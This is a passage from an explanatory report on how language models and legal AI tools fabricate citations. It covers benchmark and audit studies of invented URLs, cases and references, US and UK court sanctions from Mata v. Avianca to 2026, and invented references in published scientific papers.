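The products have changed since those tests. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still gave the old figures of 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for legal RAG systems.

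One recent brief shows that the same kind of error still occurs, though a single brief can't establish how often. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. All the cases cited in the brief were real. The court faulted the lawyer for failing to verify the output.

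*VLAIR*, an October 2025 benchmark by the American testing company Vals AI, gives a more favourable picture. It tested ChatGPT, three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy made up half of the score and required a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements.

The four AI products scored within four points of each other, and the AI was more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%, according to Decoder.ca's promotional *Alexi Validated as Legal AI Leader in Global Report* (2025). ChatGPT's overall score suggests that specialised tools have only a small advantage on such questions. The scores do not measure how often any product invented a case or cited one for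 the wrong point.

The Vals scores also leave out all the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can keep poor results private, the published scores will tend to look better than the market as a whole. CoCounsel appeared in an earlier Vals report, but that report did not test legal research.

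### Dead links and links that never existed

Outside law, most retrieval systems search the open web and cite pages by URL. A URL that fails to open may be fabricated, or it may belong to a page that has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

The researchers took existing answers to 100 research questions from ten commercial systems. Eight were models with web search, and two were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers requested every cited URL and counted it as broken if the server did not respond or returned an error other than the code websites often use to block automated visitors. They then looked up each broken URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed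 the link as stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it did not.

The table gives the results for six of the ten systems.

| System | URLs | Broken | Hallucinated (no archived copy) | Stale (archived copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
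| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The researchers call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the archive check can also make the rates too high. A real page that the Wayback Machine never saved counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. On the other hand, a URL passes if it opens any page, even an irrelevant one. The 3% to 13% range therefore estimates how many URLs never existed, not how many citations were unsupported.

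Four OpenAI models with search gave about 1,420 URLs. About 109 were broken, and the archive had none of those, so none counted as stale. At the rate of stale links in the Claude models' answers, about 70 would have been stale. Rao and colleagues think the OpenAI models may have written URLs without taking them from search results. The cause could also be technical. For example, if the models' links carried extra tracking text, the archive might have the page but not the exact address.

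Together, the two deep research agents had a higher rate of hallucinated links than the eight search models, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. Most of the difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average search model. Gemini's agent cited 113 URLs per question, so a typical report contained about 15 links with no sign of ever having existed. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, including one or two such links.

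In a larger test, three newer models with search answered 2,177 questions in 32 fields and cited 168,021 URLs. Broken links made up 4.2% of the URLs cited by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include stale links, so they are not comparable with the 3% to 13%.

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a tool that tests links, and let them correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as hallucinated, which casts doubt on the final figures because hallucinated links should be a subset of broken ones. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude,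 though a check with a real browser suggested that most of these were live.

GPT-5.1 also cited only 11 pages per question in this experiment, compared with 46 in the main test, so it may have dropped many doubtful links instead of repairing them. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained.

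### Copying the details of a known paper

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete entry for each in BibTeX, the standard format for references in many technical fields. Because the prompts named real papers, this test measures corrupted citations, not how often models invent papers.

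The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. If each field failed independently, fewer than a quarter would have been, so the errors cluster. In some entries, the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests the model had substituted a different paper. In others, the model had the right paper but got a detail such as a page number wrong.

The researchers then added a correction step using their program clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the official record without a language model. The models revised their first entries against these records, which raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and field accuracy to 91.5%. When the models had to search and use clibib in one stage, the gains were smaller, and the share of revisions that made a result worse rose from 0.8% to 4.8%. A model seems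 to copy a record more faithfully when it isn't searching at the same time.

Some of the measured gain may come from the design of the test. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build the answer key, although they checked the key against other databases. An entry revised with clibib will tend to match a key from the same source, even if that source is wrong.

### Why switching on search may not help

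These results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that search had no consistent effect on invented references. GPT-5 even invented a larger share of its references with search switched on.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Xu and colleagues set a quota of references, so a model whose search found too few papers had to supply the rest from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch asked for one named paper at a time, which a search engine can usually find. In the study of URLs, models could cite as few pages as they liked, and a citation passed if its link opened, whereas Xu and colleagues required a matching title.

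Access to search also does not guarantee that a model uses it. Xu and colleagues used a third-party service that may have run searches differently from the developers' own tools. They also switched on reasoning at the same time as search, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of search. A model that does search may still write part of the reference from memory, as the errors in the BibTeX entries suggest.

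The studies are therefore consistent with the idea that retrieval prevents fabrication when the system copies a reference from a record it has found, and does much less when the model only has the option to search. Testing this would require a log of each search and its results, matched to the references in the answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, OpenAI's interface returned the search queries and the source addresses, while Anthropic's returned the addresses but not the queries.

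## Court sanctions from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

The best-known sanctions for invented citations came out of Roberto Mata's suit against Avianca. Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, the airline asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims against international airlines. His lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

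### How the invented cases reached the court

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in New York's state courts. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for "a super search engine".

Judge Castel had the history of Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", wording each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT invented them.

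Schwartz had no licence to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. Schwartz had also looked for the full *Varghese* opinion at some point and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get.

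Neither lawyer withdrew the brief. When Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions, LoDuca got more time by claiming to be on vacation, although Schwartz was the one away. LoDuca then submitted, under oath, excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, three weeks after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

ChatGPT's statement that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" may have misled Schwartz less than his first account suggested. In May, he gave it as his reason for trusting the case. In June, he said he had asked ChatGPT about the case only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected it was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

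On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to an earlier ruling of this kind, *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, decided eight days before, in which a self-represented litigant had cited several fake cases that the court suspected an AI tool had produced.

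### Rule 11 and inherent power

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer or self-represented litigant who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. An invented opinion is not existing law, so it cannot support such an argument. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a citation after learning that it is false breaks the rule again.

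The standard for sanctions depends on who raised the problem. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the court only has to find the conduct unreasonable. If a judge acts without such a request, federal courts in New York require "subjective bad faith", which is more than ordinary carelessness. A lawyer acts in bad faith by knowing that a case is probably fake and avoiding finding out. Castel found that Schwartz had done this with *Varghese*.

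Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. This power requires bad faith too, and courts can use it to end a case. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing.

### From a fine to a lost case

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. The lawyer in that case had cited a decision that ChatGPT invented, and the court referred her to its disciplinary panel. A Colorado lawyer had already been suspended in November 2023 and served 90 days of the suspension. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, he had discovered the fabricated citations before a hearing, kept them from the court and then blamed an intern.

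The High Court in London addressed fabricated citations in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. In a second case heard with it, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The judges referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and warned that citing invented cases could be contempt of court or, at worst, the crime of perverting the course of justice.

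US penalties grew in December 2025, when a court in Illinois imposed sanctions of $50,000 and $10,000. The same month, the federal court in Oregon issued the first of two orders in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that brought the total in the case to $110,204.38, the largest figure Vaquill AI found for a US case involving a lawyer. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but left in the statements of law those cases were cited to support, which the court called a coverup.

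In the harshest outcome, a client lost its case because of its lawyer's filings. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered default judgment against Affable in the trademark suit *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, without ruling on whether the company had done anything wrong.

Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors two days later and asked him to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft and falsely claimed that he had already notified the judge. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and wrongly attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a quotation from an article on a law firm's website. In August he filed another brief that cited an invented case, even though the real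 decision he meant to cite already appeared in the suit's filings, including his own.

Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google searches and vLex, a research service with AI features, then run the brief through vLex again, an AI citation checker called Paxton AI, and a final round of AI review. He did not check the citations himself. A bar association library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he had no time to go there. He suggested that the automated check had inserted the false citations. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented them, though her findings of fact do not identify the product responsible.

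Before entering a default judgment as a sanction, courts in New York consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it formed a pattern, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Feldman's persistence after repeated warnings was the deciding factor, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against Feldman.

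On 9 October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. They had tried to collect from him directly but got "the runaround" (Eslinger, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, 2026). They asked for $43,086.59, and National Law Review reports that she awarded $38,877.59. She accepted their rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10%, mostly because Feldman practises alone and had limited means. The $4,209 reduction implies fees of $42,090, or about 73 hours of work, including time spent on the fee request.

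Penalties on this scale are unusual. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 US decisions involving lawyers. Of these, 158 included a payment above one dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. Some of the payments cover the other side's legal fees and are not fines. The largest sanctions have grown much larger since *Mata*, but the median payment is still below the $5,000 that Castel imposed.

### Appeals courts and new rules

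In 2026, several federal appeals courts ruled on filings that contained fabricated citations. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February. Before ruling in *Farris* that year, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for misconduct that included citing fake cases, as Brown describes in *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

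In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that cited only real cases but included three quotations that appear in no legal source. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The lawyer, Steven Howe, confirmed that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours.

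The judges acknowledged that Howe had admitted all this promptly and had never faced discipline in a 40-year career. But they removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal out of public funds, and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider disciplining him. His client, who was appealing a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

In these rulings, the penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the false citations, though *Farris* is a partial exception. According to Vaquill AI, the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that the lawyers would probably, or might, have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. Castel made the same point in 2023. The size of a sanction is therefore a poor guide to the number of false citations. The lawyer in *Park v. Kim* cited one invented case, while a Florida lawyer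 whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations received a fine and a referral to the state bar (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

Courts disagree on whether they need new rules. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule for AI use. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement for two years, but only on the firm in *Lnu*. For lawyers in federal court, such rules add little to Rule 11. They may help self-represented litigants more, since those litigants are less likely to know what they already commit to by signing a filing.

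### Who files, and with which tools

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. Most entries concern citations, but some concern other fabricated material. New Mexico's highest court recently fined a lawyer in an appeal of a murder conviction after ChatGPT made up police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). An entry may record only a warning, and the database omits fake citations that no court discussed.

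Willison (2025) found 116 decisions in the database on 25 May 2025, and eDiscovery Today found 149 about two weeks later. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the total had reached 712 by December, with five or six new decisions a day. A copy of the database from about the end of May 2026 lists 1,522, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for 4 June. Vaquill AI reported 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the US.

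The total has roughly tripled since December 2025, but its growth has not accelerated. Between early June and October it grew by 639, or about five a day, which is about the same rate as at the end of 2025. This rate depends partly on how quickly Charlotin and the people who send him decisions can find and enter them. The jump in early summer 2025 came just after the *Los Angeles Times* and a widely read law blog wrote about the database, and the coverage may have brought in decisions he had missed.

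Self-represented litigants account for most of the US entries. Vaquill AI counted 885 decisions involving them, compared with 587 involving lawyers. A year earlier, the figures were 160 and 114, so the self-represented share rose only slightly, from 58% to 60%.

The 50 newest decisions in the copy from late May 2026 span only eleven days. Thirty involve self-represented litigants and 20 involve lawyers. In 37 of them, the court identified at least one invented case, while six concern only false quotations or misdescribed sources. Five of the 50 led to a monetary penalty, from 100 Canadian dollars to $22,749. One entry, from California, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, and the appeals court reversed the judgment.

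Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) is the source of the earlier figures and the most detailed account of the lawyers. She took the 114 US decisions involving lawyers up to early October 2025 and looked up the lawyers' firms.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
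| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 64 of the cases and the defendant in 35. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a solo or small practice that uses ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. That describes the decisions accurately, but it does not show that such lawyers are more likely than others to file an invented case. Solo and small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and there is no count of how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also be better at catching errors before anyone outside the firm sees them. Cost is still plausibly part of the explanation, since neither Schwartz nor Feldman had a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis when they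 wrote their briefs.

Government lawyers were rare in Pfefferkorn's sample, which included a public defender and a county's attorneys but no prosecutors. In a later case, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a suit over military health coverage, the court confirmed that a federal government brief by an assistant US attorney contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what courts had decided.

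Most decisions do not identify the tool. Pfefferkorn found one named in 34 of her 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, followed by Westlaw's AI products in six and Claude in five. In the larger set from October 2026, Vaquill AI found a tool named in 117 of 587 decisions, with ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57, Claude in 14, and products sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT's lead probably reflects how many people use it, but no one knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each product. Even a named tool may not be the one that made the error. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer listed both Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not determine which was at fault.

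### Why the count does not measure the models

It would be easy to take the rise from 116 decisions to more than 2,000 as a sign that language models now invent more cases. But an invented case has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry in the database. The number of entries is roughly

briefs written with AI × share containing a false citation × share filed without a proper check × share in which someone notices × share that a court discusses and someone reports.

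Only the second factor depends directly on the model, and it also varies with what the user asks for. The others depend on lawyers, litigants, opponents and judges. All of them can change while the model stays the same.

The share of briefs with a false citation also falls much more slowly than the model's error rate. If each citation is invented with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented case is

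1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If each citation independently has an 18% chance of being fabricated, GPT-4's rate for academic references in 2023, a brief with 20 citations has a 98% chance of containing at least one fabrication. At a 2% rate, the chance is 33%. A ninefold improvement in the model therefore cuts the number of affected briefs only about threefold, and if people wrote three times as many briefs with AI, that number would return to about its original level.

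The relationship is even less intuitive when lawyers check only some citations. Suppose a lawyer looks up five of a brief's 20 citations at random, and checks and corrects the whole brief if any of the five is fake. The last column below shows how many briefs would still go to court with an invented case. The rows for 6.57% and 1.23% use Liu and colleagues' drafting rates for GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release. Those rates include some corrupted citations.

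| Rate per citation | Briefs with at least one | Still there after a check of five |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 98% | 35% |
| 6.57% | 74% | 46% |
| 2% | 33% | 24% |
| 1.23% | 22% | 16% |

A quick check usually reveals that a model with an 18% error rate is unreliable. At 6.57%, the same check more often finds nothing wrong, and more faulty briefs reach the court. So a better model can lead to more invented cases in filings, even if nobody uses AI more often or checks less carefully.

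These calculations exaggerate the effect if errors cluster. Models invent more citations on obscure subjects, so a brief with one fake case is more likely to have another. If every citation in an affected brief were fake, a ninefold fall in the error rate would cut the number of affected briefs ninefold. The true reduction is probably between threefold and ninefold. Feldman's brief, with 14 invented cases out of 60, is consistent with some clustering.

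Courts and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for, and careless filings are easy to spot. In a New York suit, a magistrate judge found a leftover line in a brief that offered "a revised and more coherent version of the text" (National Law Review, *Three Strikes and You're Out*). Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and National Law Review suggests that the fee award in *Flycatcher* may give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations. Each of these developments would raise the count of cases without any change in the models. Invented cases dominate the database, perhaps because they are easy to find, even though legal research tools with retrieval more often misdescribe real cases than invent them.

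No one knows how many fabricated citations courts have missed. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) calls the 719 decisions listed at the time "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation, and adds that the errors courts miss are what make the problem dangerous. Decisions can also come months after the model was used. Feldman filed his first brief in June 2025, and Failla did not rule on it until February 2026, so an entry dated 2026 may concern a model that its developer has already replaced. The database cannot be sorted by model to correct for this delay, because no tool is named in four out of five of the US decisions involving lawyers.

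## Invented references in published papers

Court records include only the invented cases that someone noticed. Scientific papers allow a fuller count because researchers can look up every reference in a large collection. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimate that papers from 2025 in the four collections they searched contain 146,932 hallucinated references.

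### Separating inventions from ordinary errors

The four collections are arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science and law repository SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as websites, or had titles that the software had parsed badly. Removing the non-academic sources with GPT-4o-mini cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%.

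They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers cited the same title. The second rule lets through an invented reference that several papers have already cited.

Some real references still match nothing, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any individual reference as hallucinated. The unmatched share was fairly stable in each collection until late 2022, so they treated that level as their method's error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had been unmatched before language models and 1.4% were unmatched now, they would estimate that 0.4% were hallucinated.

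This assumes that the method's errors stayed constant. If the indexes had become slower to add new papers after 2022, some real references would also have been counted in the excess. But the researchers report that sensitivity tests gave similar results. On arXiv, the excess was also larger in subfields where abstracts contained more of the wording typical of language models (a correlation of 0.44).

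The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Papers searched | References searched | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

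PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total, although the researchers searched only a tenth of its recent papers. Its count is too large to have come from that sample alone, so they must have scaled it up. To get the figure of 146,932 for the year, they also assumed that the trend continued from September to December.

SSRN's high rate may be less reliable than the others. A count of 767 at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references that month. If the SSRN data cover the same years as the arXiv data, the monthly average is nearly ten times that.

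### A few in each paper

Zhao and colleagues found that the rise extends beyond a small number of very bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to 10% unmatched rose by 3.6 points. SSRN had more of the worst papers, and the same two shares rose there by 2.0 and 7.4 points.

Authors who cite invented work tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27%. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones.

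By 2025, these authors had largely caught up in the number of papers they published each year. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced researchers produce many more papers. But early-career researchers normally increase their output faster than established ones, so the gap would probably have narrowed somewhat without language models.

Invented references also credit real people with work they did not do. The real researchers whose names appeared in them had 69% more publications than researchers named in genuine references from the same month and field. A model that fills in the names that appear most often in its training data would produce this pattern.

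### Two other audits

Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection for a 2026 letter in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of articles with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected articles, 91% had only one or two fabricated references.

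The *Lancet* audit and Zhao and colleagues' study both find the steepest rise starting in mid-2024, but they differ on the scale. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the *Lancet* total for more than three years. Much of the gap probably exists because, as Practical Neurology notes, the *Lancet* audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and many invented references have none. The audit's researchers also estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed.

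In Xu and colleagues' audit, 604 of the 56,381 conference papers (1.07%) had at least one reference that was untraceable or had wrong details. The share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. That was about 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025, compared with about 130 if the share had stayed at the earlier average.

### Untraceable references before ChatGPT

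Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, suggest that people rarely invent citations themselves and say they know of no reported cases. Xu and colleagues' data suggest that untraceable references, at least, were not so rare. The reference to the non-existent "Heimdallr" paper appeared at a security conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

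Xu and colleagues do not count untraceable references by year, but their totals give a minimum for 2020 to 2022. The eight conferences accepted 20,305 papers in those years, and at least 0.76% of them, or about 154, had a bad reference. Only 133 papers in the whole six years had a reference to a real work with wrong details, so at least 20 or so of the 2020 to 2022 papers must have had an untraceable reference. If the mix of errors was the same throughout the six years, the number was over 100.

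Some of these references may be to real documents. One group of researchers kept citing a supposed paper on detecting tampered hardware, which Xu and colleagues suspect may be an internal document that outsiders cannot see. Authors also copy mistakes from each other, which is probably why 16 papers in the audit cite AugMix under the same wrong title. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* also describes deliberate fraud by paper mills, businesses that have sold fictitious research since the 1960s, often with fabricated citations.

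An untraceable reference in a new paper does not prove that a language model wrote it. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the earlier error level. The *Lancet* audit could not determine what caused the fabrications it found.

### What moderators and reviewers miss

Moderators screen submissions to arXiv, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, the hallucination rate in these manuscripts was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted papers. Bad references often accompany other problems, so moderators stop a disproportionate share of them, but 78.8% of the bad references still reached the site.

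Peer review does not remove many hallucinated references either. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may do somewhat better if the sample includes real works missing from the indexes, since reviewers had no reason to remove those. The top tenth of journals by impact had markedly lower rates of hallucinated references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but rates in between showed no clear trend.

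Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers suggests that invented references get published partly because reviewers do not check references thoroughly. Of the only 30 respondents who answered the questions for reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake reference. With so few reviewers, the true share who do not check thoroughly could easily be from 60% to almost 90%.

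Of the 94 researchers in *GHOSTCITE*'s survey, 39 admitted to pasting in BibTeX entries without checking them, though 86 said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they had cited papers the tools suggested without having read them. *GHOSTCITE* also claims that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often, but the survey only asked about their habits and did not examine their papers.

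### Bans, rejections and retractions

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv would be tougher on authors who do not check a model's output. 404 Media reported that they face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this, such as hallucinated references.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv considers the ban enforcement of its existing rules. He said arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can also report them. After a year, a banned author can ask to return, but may first have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at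 scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

The chairs of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, issued guidelines for 2026 that warn against fabricated citations. *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure alone does not catch false references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. PLOS said it was considering automated screening. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to judge.

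At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz favors retraction only when a paper's conclusions depend on the false references, and a correction when one or two are incidental.

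Resnik and Hosseini make a similar distinction when deciding what counts as research misconduct. US federal policy defines fabrication as making up data or results. Most citations are neither, but the studies cited in a review article are its data. If a review finds that 5 of 100 articles report a certain drug reaction, and a chatbot invented those five, the finding is false. The policy also requires the author to have acted at least recklessly. Resnik and Hosseini argue that it is reckless to use a tool known to invent references and not check its output.

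### Why published rates are lower than test rates

Even SSRN's 1.91% is far below the rates in most tests of models. Zhao and colleagues regard the test rates as an upper bound, because the tests leave out human checking. Most references in a paper also do not come from a model. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 72.6% of respondents mainly got their reference details from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 17.9% from publishers' sites and 4.8% from other papers.

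The published rate is roughly

share of references written by a model × share of those that are invented × share of inventions that nobody removes.

If models invent 20% of the references they write, arXiv's 0.39% rate of invented references could mean that models wrote about 2% of all references and nobody removed the invented ones. It could also mean that models wrote about 20% of all references and people removed nine in ten of the invented ones. None of the audits measured how many references models wrote or how many invented ones people removed.

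As with court filings, wider use or less checking could increase the number of invented references even as models improve, so the rise does not show that newer models invent more of them. OpenAI's main models invented references at about the same rate from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so much of the steep rise from mid-2024 probably came from changes in how people used models.

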